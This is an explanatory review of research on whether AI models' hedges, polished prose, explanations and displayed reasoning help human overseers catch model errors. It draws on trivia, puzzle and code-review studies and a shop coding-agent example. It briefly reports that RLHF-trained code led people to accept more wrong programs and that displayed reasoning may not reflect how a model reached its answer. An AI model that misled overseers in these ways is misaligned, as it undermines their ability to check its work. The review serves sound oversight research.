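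A long explanation can therefore weaken the effect of its own hedge. If the shop's coding agent writes "I'm not sure" and then argues for the race condition for a hundred words, the length raises the owner's confidence again after the hedge has lowered it.

To see the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For example, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was low and discarded them when it was high.

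| Model | Readers' AUC, default explanations | Readers' AUC, matched wording | Model's own AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Matching closed about one-third to two-thirds of the gap between readers and models. Readers also became better calibrated. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between their confidence and the model's accuracy fell from 26 points to 15.

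However, the gain was simulated, because participants saw wording that matched the model's confidence mixed with wording that didn't. They therefore had no chance to learn to take the hedges seriously, and the effect could be larger with practice on matched wording alone.

The gain probably also looks bigger than it is because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data they used to measure it. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, which is still above 0.59 but below 0.69.

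Asking the models to explain why they were not sure changed their wording, but it also sometimes made their arguments worse. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a physics question about two colliding carts, but one of its "not sure" explanations ended by endorsing a different answer. Readers may have been reacting to the weak argument rather than the hedge.

A follow-up with 81 participants reduced this problem by having the models rewrite their default explanations to sound more or less certain. Readers' AUC was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2, so tone seems to have an effect even when the argument stays much the same.

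### Recognising a bad answer without finding a better one

Better judgement did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants first rated the model's answer and then chose one themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model, scoring 51% to GPT-3.5's 52% and 45% to PaLM 2's 47%. Matched wording made no difference to this.

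When participants rejected the model's answer, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 39% of cases, corrected a wrong one in about 33%, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 28%.

Hedges made Kim's participants more accurate, but not Steyvers's. A likely reason is that Kim's participants could check the model's answers. They could search the web, and this worked well enough for the group with no AI to score 74.2%. Steyvers's participants were supposed to rely on the model's response and their own knowledge, which was limited for most of them.

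The number of answer options could explain part of the contrast. Kim's questions had two possible answers, so disbelieving a wrong answer was enough to get the question right. Steyvers's had four, so a participant who rejected a wrong answer still had three to choose from. With only two options, the same decisions to depart from the model's answer would have been right about 61% of the time instead of 33%, even though the participants knew no more.

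In Kim's results, hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. A first-person hedge reduced acceptance of right answers by about 3% and of wrong answers by about 15%, relative to unhedged answers in the same group. Impersonal hedges reduced acceptance by about 12% and 23%, respectively. If hedges had simply made people reject answers indiscriminately, they would have reduced acceptance of both equally. The difference suggests that people who saw a hedge also used other information to decide which answers to reject. They may have searched the web or noticed that an explanation didn't make sense.

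Neither experiment compared people who could check the answers with people who couldn't, so they can't settle the question. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, and the researchers varied whether Theta's answers included explanations and sources.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. They could evidently use a source or a visible contradiction to tell right answers from wrong ones.

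This shows that being able to check helps even without a hedge, but not how much a hedge adds. The cleanest test would use questions with several possible answers and show the same hedged and unhedged responses to people with and without web access. Until someone runs it, the idea that signaling doubt helps mainly when readers can check is plausible and fits the evidence, but is not established.

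If it is right, details that let readers check a claim, such as order 4417 in the shop's bug report, matter as much as the hedge.

### Do people open the sources?

Kim's study found mixed evidence on whether hedges prompt readers to check answers. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported using their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. Those who saw impersonal hedges spent longer on hedged answers (2.23 minutes against 1.84).

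But hedges didn't get people to open the links in the system's answers. In the first-person group, people were, if anything, less likely to click on a link in a hedged answer (9.9% against 14.3%, not significant). Many people seem to have had a fixed habit. In the impersonal group, 50 of the 94 participants never opened a link, and 17 opened at least one for every question. People who read "I'm not sure" may also have seen little point in following the same system's links and preferred to search for themselves.

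In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) report a small pilot that found the opposite. They gave six people trivia answers with a button for viewing the source. The participants opened it 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. Unlike Kim's participants, they weren't allowed to search elsewhere, so the source was their only way to check.

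Hedges lowered participants' acceptance of answers with unrelated sources from 60% to 50%, and of answers with supporting sources from 63% to 57%. When participants had opened the source, they accepted 58% of answers with supporting sources and 16% of answers with unrelated ones.

Six participants are too few to support much of a conclusion, and Sohn and colleagues ran no significance tests. Their figures also imply that participants who left the source unopened accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one. Participants presumably couldn't tell the two kinds of source apart without opening them, so this gap is probably noise, and other differences in the study could be too.

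*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty in an answer. Some participants saw uncertainty for the whole answer, others for particular relations within it, and others for individual tokens (words or parts of words). Participants often took these signals as a cue to slow down and cross-check, especially when the question was complex, the reasoning was inconsistent or a link turned out to be broken.

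However, 12 participants who saw uncertainty information for relations didn't verify anything, compared with 5 who saw it for whole answers and 4 who saw it for tokens. Some of them said they trusted the AI, and others found its answers reliable or complete enough. A few participants also noticed that the displayed certainty didn't always match the quality of the answer, which made them less willing to rely on it.

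These counts are small, but they are some evidence against marking doubt claim by claim. Specific doubts might give the impression that someone has already examined the answer carefully, so some readers might feel less need to check it themselves, even though they know exactly what to look up.

### The same hedge in other settings

How much readers discount a hedged claim also depends on what they are used to. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game like the capital-city one, but with several AI agents.

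In one experiment, two agents used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's", but one otherwise sounded certain and the other unsure. Players relied on these phrases significantly less when the agent that usually sounded certain used them. Players apparently judged each phrase against how the agent normally spoke, so "I believe it's" came across as doubt from that agent and as relative confidence from the other.

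This favours models that hedge selectively. If a model hedges everything, its milder hedges may start to sound like confidence.

Reliance also depended on features unrelated to accuracy. Adding "I'm happy to help!" before the same phrase raised it by almost 3%. Players also relied more on the agents in subjects that involve calculation than in subjects like law, even when the wording was equally confident. So even if a developer matched a model's wording perfectly to its confidence, people would still check its answers more in some subjects than in others.

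The language people read in makes a larger difference. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* studied 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language, and chose each time whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. On average, participants relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

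Participants relied more on Japanese openings than on English ones at every level of confidence, including openings that expressed doubt. The same people answered in both languages, so the difference can't be due to Japanese speakers being more trusting in general.

A likelier reason is that hedging is more common in Japanese and so warns readers less. When prompted to express some degree of confidence, GPT-4o produced expressions that were weak 59% of the time in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English. The categories may not be quite equivalent, though, because the common Japanese expressions that raters classed as weak included the ordinary phrase for "I think it's X", while the common English ones were more like "It could be X".

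The researchers also estimated the chance that a strongly worded answer would be wrong and that a reader would rely on it. For GPT-4o, this was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese, although the model hedged far more often in Japanese. A hedging style that works well for English readers could lead Japanese readers to accept more errors, even if the translation is accurate.

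## Does polished prose make people check less?

Polish can make a claim more believable, but the effect is very small when only the text's appearance is polished. There is little evidence that making a text rougher gets people to check it more carefully.

Most of the experiments on hedging left the rest of the prose as smooth as before. A developer might go further and have the model write less well where it is unsure, on the theory that readers check smooth prose less carefully. The shop's coding agent could, for example, show its race condition diagnosis in pale grey type, write it in clumsy sentences, leave out order 4417, or state its conclusion without an argument.

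All of these changes make the report less polished, but they affect the owner differently. Grey type slows reading but removes no information. Clumsy sentences can make it hard to tell what the agent is claiming. Leaving out order 4417 removes a detail the owner could quickly look up, and leaving out the argument removes reasoning the owner could find fault with. Most of the research concerns type and colour, and its results may not apply to the other changes.

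### How easy reading comes to feel like truth

Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in and understands a text. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists things that affect it, including the contrast between letters and background, the legibility of handwriting and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. None of these has any bearing on whether a statement is true. Ease can be a reasonable clue to truth, since a statement that fits what someone already knows is often easy to take in. But people are usually thought to feel the ease without noticing its source, so they can mistake the effect of clear print for a sign that the statement is true.

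Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which Reber and Schwarz classed as highly visible, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the highly visible statements true significantly more often than chance, and the less visible ones at chance level. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

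In a much larger body of research, experimenters make statements easier to process by repeating them. Typically, people read some statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones. On average, they rate the repeated statements as truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for missing small studies with weak or null results. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones. The effect persists when people earn money for accuracy, and even when they have the relevant knowledge.

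Repetition differs from polish, though, and it may not work only by making a statement easier to process. Ye and colleagues describe a rival explanation: repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, and the statement seems true because those links fit together. This effect would not make a well-written bug report more convincing to an owner who reads it once.

*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) directly compared the effects of repetition and visual contrast. Participants read trivia statements, then later rated the truth of a mix of paraphrases and new statements. Half of each kind appeared in high contrast and half in low. The paraphrases looked different from the originals but kept their meaning, so any extra ease in processing them came mainly from the repeated meaning.

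In the first experiment, 132 people rated truth on a six-point scale. Repeated content raised the average rating by 0.43 points, while high contrast raised it by only 0.10. In the second experiment, with 102 people, the increases were 0.82 and 0.24. Contrast had a much larger effect than repetition when people rated how pretty the statements looked. People apparently rely most on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question they are answering.

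Even the small effect of contrast may not be real. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them any truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

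So if the shop's agent showed its diagnosis in grey, the owner would probably believe it almost as readily as before. The wording could matter more, because it affects how easily the owner understands the diagnosis, but repeated trivia is only loosely comparable to a well-written argument. These experiments also measured belief and gave participants no chance to check anything. Someone who believes a claim has less reason to check it, but we can only guess how much less.

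### Readers can learn what ease means

People can also unlearn the link between ease and truth. Vogel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that taught participants to associate high contrast with false statements and low contrast with true ones. The participants then judged repeated statements as less likely to be true than new ones, reversing the usual effect. In a later experiment that varied contrast and repetition at the same time, participants applied the new lesson only to contrast and still treated repetition as a sign of truth.

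If a model always put its doubtful claims in grey text, its users could presumably learn to distrust grey text. The grey would then work as a label, like a hedge, whether or not it was hard to read.

Learning of this kind depends on finding out which claims were false. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, to 254 Czech speakers and asked them which was which. Participants started with wrong ideas about the style and readability of AI text. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate and better calibrated. Those who weren't told made the most errors when they felt most confident.

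That task was about authorship, and spotting a wrong claim may be harder to learn. Feedback is also slower in ordinary work. The shop's owner might take weeks to discover that a smoothly written diagnosis was wrong, and would never find out if nobody complained about a second charge.

### Does harder reading make people think harder?

Rough text could still be useful if the effort of reading it made people more careful. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported such an effect in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

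Students who took the test in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 problems on average, compared with 1.90 in a normal font. Alter and colleagues proposed that the hard-to-read font made the problems themselves seem harder, and that students therefore thought harder about them.

This famous result doesn't hold up. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts, 13 of which they ran themselves. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.43 problems with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hard-to-read font ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, which rules out a gain close to the original 0.55.

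About 70% of those participants came from a single online experiment, but Meyer and colleagues also found no effect when they counted each experiment equally. Participants did slightly better with the hard-to-read font in five of the 16 replications, slightly better with the normal font in ten, and equally well with both in one. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The original result came entirely from one problem, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. In the hard-to-read group, 16 of 20 students solved it, compared with 4 of 20 in the normal group. Half of another 300 Princeton students solved it, so the normal group probably did unusually badly by chance.

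After early failures to replicate the effect, Alter and colleagues suggested that it occurs only in people who can benefit from more thought. This is reasonable, since thinking longer won't help someone who can't solve the problem anyway. Meyer and colleagues tested the suggestion in several ways. The font made no difference in four experiments at Yale (2.16 problems solved with the normal font, 2.09 with the harder-to-read one), or among people who could solve all three problems once they knew that the tempting answers were wrong. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, however good participants were with numbers.

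In the experiments that measured time, people typically took 53 seconds over the test with the hard-to-read font, compared with 50 with the normal one. If the font had made the problems seem harder, it should also have made people less confident in their answers, but an earlier team had found that it didn't. People may have spent the extra three seconds just making out the letters.

### Spotting a false premise

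Questions that contain a mistake are closer to an overseer's job than maths puzzles are. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people tend to answer "two", although it was Noah who took them. An overseer faces a similar problem when a report discusses the remedy as though the diagnosis were settled. If the shop's agent writes three paragraphs about how to add a lock to the order queue, the owner may think only about the lock and never ask whether there was a race condition.

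Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that people were better at catching such mistakes when the question was in a hard-to-read font, but Meyer and Frederick failed to replicate the result for the Moses question. One failed replication doesn't settle the matter, and a hard-to-read font could in principle help people notice a wrong name even if it can't help them with arithmetic. But the original finding now has little other support, because the same idea has done badly in tests of other kinds of reasoning.

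Alter and colleagues also reported a benefit on syllogisms, short arguments in which a believable conclusion may not follow from the premises. Meyer and colleagues point out that this result rested on only two syllogisms, because the original researchers excluded four comparable ones that didn't show the effect. Four of five later attempts to replicate it failed. Collins (2025) adds in *The study that just won't die* that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, also found no effect.

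Collins was responding to a Harvard Business Review article that recommended that an AI transcription tool show words in a harder-to-read font so that people would scrutinise the text and find more errors. This is very close to the idea of making a model's prose less polished where the model is uncertain, and Collins traces the recommendation to the 2007 experiments. Designers who follow it should expect people to read more slowly and catch no more errors.

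### Clumsy sentences and tangled code

An ugly font doesn't change the wording of a text, but a clumsy sentence can obscure what the writer is claiming. The font experiments therefore don't rule out that bad writing makes people more careful, but they give no reason to expect it. Some evidence suggests that bad writing makes people less careful.

In the disputed study by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong programs after RLHF, which also made the programs harder to read. Other things about the programs changed too, so the result can't show that poor readability led people to accept more errors. It could have, though, because reading a program is one of the main ways to check it, and a reader who has to work out what the code does has less time to ask whether it's right.

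Clumsy writing might still lower trust, since an owner who reads a muddled diagnosis may reasonably suspect that the agent was muddled too. But the owner would then doubt the whole report, including the reliable count of double charges, and wouldn't know from the writing what to look up. An owner who has never seen the agent write badly might not even realize that the bad writing is supposed to mean anything.

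### Believing a fluent fabrication

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished prose used to be a rough sign of competence because it took education and effort to produce. Language models have made it almost effortless, so readers who still treat it as a sign of competence can be misled by well-written nonsense.

To test this, they asked 81 people to read short academic summaries and rate how factual they were, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The topics were silk, matcha and quantum computing, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported expert knowledge of them. Some summaries were accurate. Others matched them in length, tone and scholarly style but contained inventions, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in the history of silk.

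Each participant read one summary with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a sidebar showing how many of its claims had support from sources (for example, "5/5 Claims Verified").

| What accompanied the summary | Average rating, fabricated | Average rating, accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Count of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

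With no label, participants rated the fabrications slightly higher than the accurate summaries, though the difference was not significant. One participant described judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed", so at least some people seem to treat smooth prose as a sign of truth.

However, every summary in the experiment was well written, so the results can't show whether the polish caused the mistakes. People who know little about the history of silk might have believed in the Hua Dynasty just as readily if the prose had been bad. The researchers also measured only what people believed, not whether they tried to check anything.

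Another weakness of the comparison is that the unlabelled fabrications were about silk and matcha, while the unlabelled accurate summary was about quantum computing. Laypeople may find a true account of quantum computing less believable than an invented account of tea, so the difference in topics could have hidden some ability to tell true from false.

The sidebar made the largest difference, without any change to the prose. Participants rated accurate summaries 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones when the sidebar showed them the count of verified claims. That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers made sure the sidebar was always right, and topics again differed between the accurate and fabricated summaries. When they tried to compute such a signal automatically for 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, an older model, it separated sound answers from fabricated ones with an AUC of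 0.54, barely better than chance.

A reliable signal is therefore hard to build. But if one existed, readers could use it on polished text without the writing having to be made worse. Research on repeated statements gives this some support. Ye and colleagues report that explicitly labelling a statement as false has eliminated the effect of repetition, while a vaguer note that fact-checkers dispute it made little difference.

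### When a model shows its reasoning

An argument can make a claim more convincing even when it is written plainly. Many products show users a model's chain of thought (the steps it writes out before it answers) or a summary of it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that showing this reasoning can lead people to defer to a model when they shouldn't.

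In their account, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a model look like something that thinks. People don't defer to everyone who can think, but many users also believe that AI is more objective or more capable than they are. If they think a superior mind has worked through the problem, they may accept its conclusion in place of their own judgement. The displayed steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

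The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't test its account of why people defer. It cites relevant experiments, mostly from medicine. In one, specific explanations seemed to make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In another, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". The effect varies with the reader. When shown AI explanations in a test on skin conditions, laypeople deferred more than doctors did, and experienced doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice.

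Lack and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to explain their answers. In the earlier experiment with the fictional model Theta, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. If the model had given no explanation, they would have had no contradiction to notice.

The same problem arises with detail. Shortening an explanation lowers readers' trust, as Steyvers and colleagues found, but it does so for right answers too. If the shop's owner received a diagnosis with no log entry or argument, they might be suspicious, but they would have to investigate from scratch to check it.

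Explanations and details probably lower scrutiny more than fonts or colours do, because readers take them for evidence. Sometimes they are evidence, so removing them all can't restore careful checking. It makes more sense to remove only the unsupported ones. The shop's agent should drop the detail about milliseconds and keep the reference to order 4417.

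## How well must a model know when it is wrong?

How well a model must know when it is wrong depends on how often it is wrong. Hedges that only roughly track its errors still help an overseer find them if one claim in five is wrong, but if only one in fifty is wrong, such hedges fall almost entirely on correct claims. Some current models judge their own answers well enough on short factual questions, but the evidence is much less encouraging for models judging their own code.

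Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, and Steyvers and colleagues only simulated well-placed hedges. A newer experiment tested both accurate hedges and hedges that followed a model's own uncertainty.

### Accurate hedges and a model's own hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle that two partners, a Helper and a Worker, solve together. Only the Helper sees the target pattern of four pieces, and only the Worker sees the 24 similar-looking pieces to choose from. The Helper describes a piece, and the Worker picks one, places it and reports back. In the recorded games used for the experiment, the Helpers were people and the Worker was GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

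The Worker's reports often just repeated the Helper's words. If the Helper asked for the pink spiral and two pieces matched that description, the Worker might reply only that the pink spiral was in place.

The researchers showed extracts from these games to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who took the Helper's role. For each placement, participants rated how sure the Worker sounded and how likely it was to have picked the right piece. They then chose to proceed, ask for a change, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions.

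| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | How sure the Worker sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description plus accurate hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Description plus the model's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

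For the accurate hedges, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For the model's own hedges, they asked GPT-4.1 separately for a probability for each of the 24 pieces, and added a hedge whenever it spread its probabilities widely enough.

With the original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones (AUC 0.50, which is chance). With descriptions and accurate hedges, they accepted only 36% of wrong placements but still accepted 74% of right ones.

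About half of that improvement came from adding the description, which cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points. Adding accurate hedges cut it by another 21 points, though this effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The description left the Worker sounding as sure as before, but participants could compare it with the instruction and notice, for example, that a spiral turned the wrong way. It barely increased how many correct placements they rejected, and the Worker didn't need to know when it was wrong. Order 4417 gives readers of the shop's bug report a similar detail to check. The hedges worked by making the Worker sound unsure. Participants accepted 34% of the wrong placements that carried a hedge, compared with 59% when they saw only the description.

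The model's own hedges did much worse. The model hedged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, and participants accepted right placements only 10 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 21.5 points with the description alone. This difference was not significant, so the hedges may not have done harm overall, but they had no detectable benefit. The clearest harm was on the 13 right placements, which participants accepted 49% of the time with the hedge and 87% without it.

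The experiment was a very hard test for GPT-4.1, which got about 64% of the placements wrong. Of the placements it hedged, 69% were wrong, so a hedge carried almost no information. The model's stated probabilities separated right placements from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.65 across all the recorded games, but only 0.50, no better than chance, on the placements in this experiment. The accurate hedges never fell on a right placement, which no real model could manage. The experiment therefore compared nearly useless hedges with perfectly precise ones, and it can't show how people would respond to hedges of middling quality.

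Participants also found the versions that helped them less smooth to use. They rated smoothness at 4.1 out of 5 with the original messages, 3.3 with accurate hedges and 3.0 when they could see the board. A company that chose a design by these ratings would pick the one whose users caught the fewest errors.

### What a reader can infer from a hedge

Let $p$ be the share of a model's claims that are wrong. Suppose the model hedges a share $h$ of its wrong claims and a share $f$ of its right ones. Then $ph$ of all claims are wrong and hedged, and $(1-p)f$ are right and hedged. The chance that a hedged claim is wrong is

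$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hedged}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a model hedges 60% of its errors and 20% of its correct claims. If it is wrong 20% of the time, 1,000 claims contain 200 errors, of which it hedges 120. It also hedges 160 of the 800 correct claims. About 43% of the hedged claims are wrong, so a reader has good reason to check each one.

Now suppose the model improves until only 2% of its claims are wrong, but it still hedges the same share of its errors and the same share of its right claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it hedges 12 of its 20 errors and 196 of its 980 right claims, so only about 6% of its hedges are on errors.

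| Error rate | Hedges per 1,000 claims | Hedged claims that are wrong | Unhedged claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280 | 43% | 11% |
| 5% | 220 | 14% | 3% |
| 2% | 208 | 6% | 1% |

The hedges in the last row are still somewhat useful. A reader who checks only hedged claims finds one error for every 17 checks, compared with one for every 50 when checking at random. If each check takes the shop's owner an hour, checking the hedged claims is worthwhile as long as an undetected error does more harm than losing about 17 hours of work. But the owner will also find that 16 out of 17 hedged claims are correct, and may start ignoring the hedges.

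To keep hedges as informative as in the first row, the model with a 2% error rate would have to hedge 60% of its errors but only about 1.6% of its right claims. If confidence in right and wrong claims follows bell curves of equal width, this requires an AUC of about 0.95, compared with about 0.78 for the original hedges. So as a model makes fewer errors, it must get better at telling them from its right claims to keep its hedges equally informative.

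Hedges that models add without being asked identify errors less accurately than the hedges in this example. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, a hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time and an unhedged one 40.2%. If a model with a 2% error rate hedged the same share of its wrong answers and the same share of its right answers as those models did, about 4% of its hedged answers would be wrong.

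A developer could instead add hedges by rule. Poelitz and colleagues tested a rule that hedged whenever a model's uncertainty was at or above its median. For GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, the rule hedged 68% of wrong placements and 41% of right ones. Of the hedged placements, 45% were wrong, compared with 33% of all placements.

### The errors that carry no hedge

In the example with a 20% error rate, the model leaves 80 errors per 1,000 claims unhedged. Before it started to hedge, one claim in five was wrong, so a reader had some reason to doubt every claim. Now only one unhedged claim in nine is wrong, and readers who learn this will reasonably trust unhedged claims more, including the 80 that are wrong.

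Whether readers accept more errors in total depends on two changes. Suppose hedging lowers acceptance of hedged errors by $d$ percentage points and raises acceptance of unhedged errors by $r$ points. The share of all errors that readers accept then changes by

$$(1-h)\,r - h\,d$$

Total false acceptances rise when $h$ is less than $r/(r+d)$. With $h = 0.6$, they rise only if the extra trust in unhedged errors is more than 1.5 times the lost trust in hedged ones.

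With the model's own hedges in the puzzle experiment, participants accepted hedged errors 16 points less often and unhedged errors 6 points more often (62% against 56%). At those rates, hedging would increase total false acceptances if the model hedged less than about 27% of its errors. However, the 6-point increase is only descriptive and could easily be noise. With accurate hedges, acceptance of unhedged errors instead fell from 51% to 37%. Participants may have become warier of everything the Worker said, as Kim's participants seem to have done after reading "I'm not sure".

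Warning labels are known to make people trust unmarked claims more, which *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) calls the implied truth effect. The paper describes a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, and one person who tried it worried that people would assume the text without highlights was fine. The effect may grow with experience. Participants in the puzzle experiment never found out which placements were right, so they couldn't learn how far to trust a plain message. Players in the capital-city game, who got feedback and saw reliable wording, learned to rely on sure wording almost every time.

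The effect of hedges also depends on how the overseer chose claims to check before. Suppose an overseer who used to check a random share $s$ of claims now checks only the hedged ones, and that a check always reveals an error. If $h$ is the share of errors that are hedged, the overseer used to miss a share $1-s$ of the errors and now misses $1-h$, so the overseer accepts more false claims than before whenever $s$ is greater than $h$.

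An overseer who used to check all 1,000 claims caught every error. If that overseer now checks only the 280 hedged claims, they miss 80 errors but make 720 fewer checks, which may or may not be a good trade. An overseer who only had time for 280 checks used to catch 56 errors on average, and now catches 120 by checking the hedged claims.

Confidence-matched writing is therefore most useful to overseers who can check only a small part of a model's work. Where people now check all of it, for example because mistakes are dangerous, it could make things worse by giving them a reason to stop checking everything.

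### Some mistakes don't feel like guesses

To see when a model is wrong but confident, Poelitz and colleagues replayed moments from the puzzle with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Making the Helper's instruction vaguer caused all three models to pick the wrong piece more often and also to become less certain. Adding pieces that looked like the right one again reduced accuracy sharply, but it raised the models' uncertainty only about a fifth as much. The models often switched their top choice to one look-alike and were almost as sure of it as they had been of the right piece, instead of dividing their probability among the look-alikes.

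The shop's agent could make the same kind of mistake. If the owner's request is vague, the agent may well express doubt. But if a retry after a timeout leaves the same trace in the logs as a race condition, the agent may mistake the retry for a race condition and report the wrong diagnosis without a hedge.

### Three ways to measure a model's doubt

On short questions, recent results mostly favour self-report over repeated samples and internal probabilities.

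In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the answer key, the figures separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude. The more accurate model in the example would need an AUC about this high. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so these estimates are rough.

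The researchers also asked each question three more times and measured how often the new answers agreed with the first. This measure had an AUC of only 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude. It missed errors that the models repeated. All three new answers matched the first in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

Repeated sampling may work less well on models that reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. When the larger model got the same maths problem wrong twice, it gave the same wrong answer 30% of the time with reasoning off and 49% with it on. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons across five sets of questions.

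Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so it is still worth having, but the remaining errors are harder to detect by looking for disagreement between samples. Althoubi cites earlier work in which a sampling-based measure had an AUC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples. For errors that the model repeated every time, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found self-report better than agreement for the same number of samples. In mathematics, averaging the model's stated confidence over eight samples raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.81. The gains were less than half as large in the humanities and in other sciences.

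Internal probabilities have other problems. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1's probabilities for its chosen piece averaged 97%, although it was right 53% of the time. A developer could correct this overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities, but that didn't make them better at finding errors. They separated right from wrong placements only about as well as self-report did (both had an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.65). Developers who use a model through its provider often can't see these probabilities, and the researchers couldn't get them for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. In Althoubi's smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off but of a wrong answer with reasoning on.

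Another option is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models arithmetic problems with errors planted in the early steps. Their probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. A model's internal activity can reflect an early error whether or not the model goes on to recover from it.

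Self-report has weaknesses too. When Meyer, Rossi and colleagues reworded the confidence question and left the answer unchanged, the reported confidence crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of answers. Whether a hedge appears could therefore depend on how a developer phrases the question. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether self-report ranks above or below internal probabilities can depend on how researchers compare them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that self-report did not reliably separate right from wrong answers across families of models. In one DeepSeek setting, average confidence was nearly the same for both.

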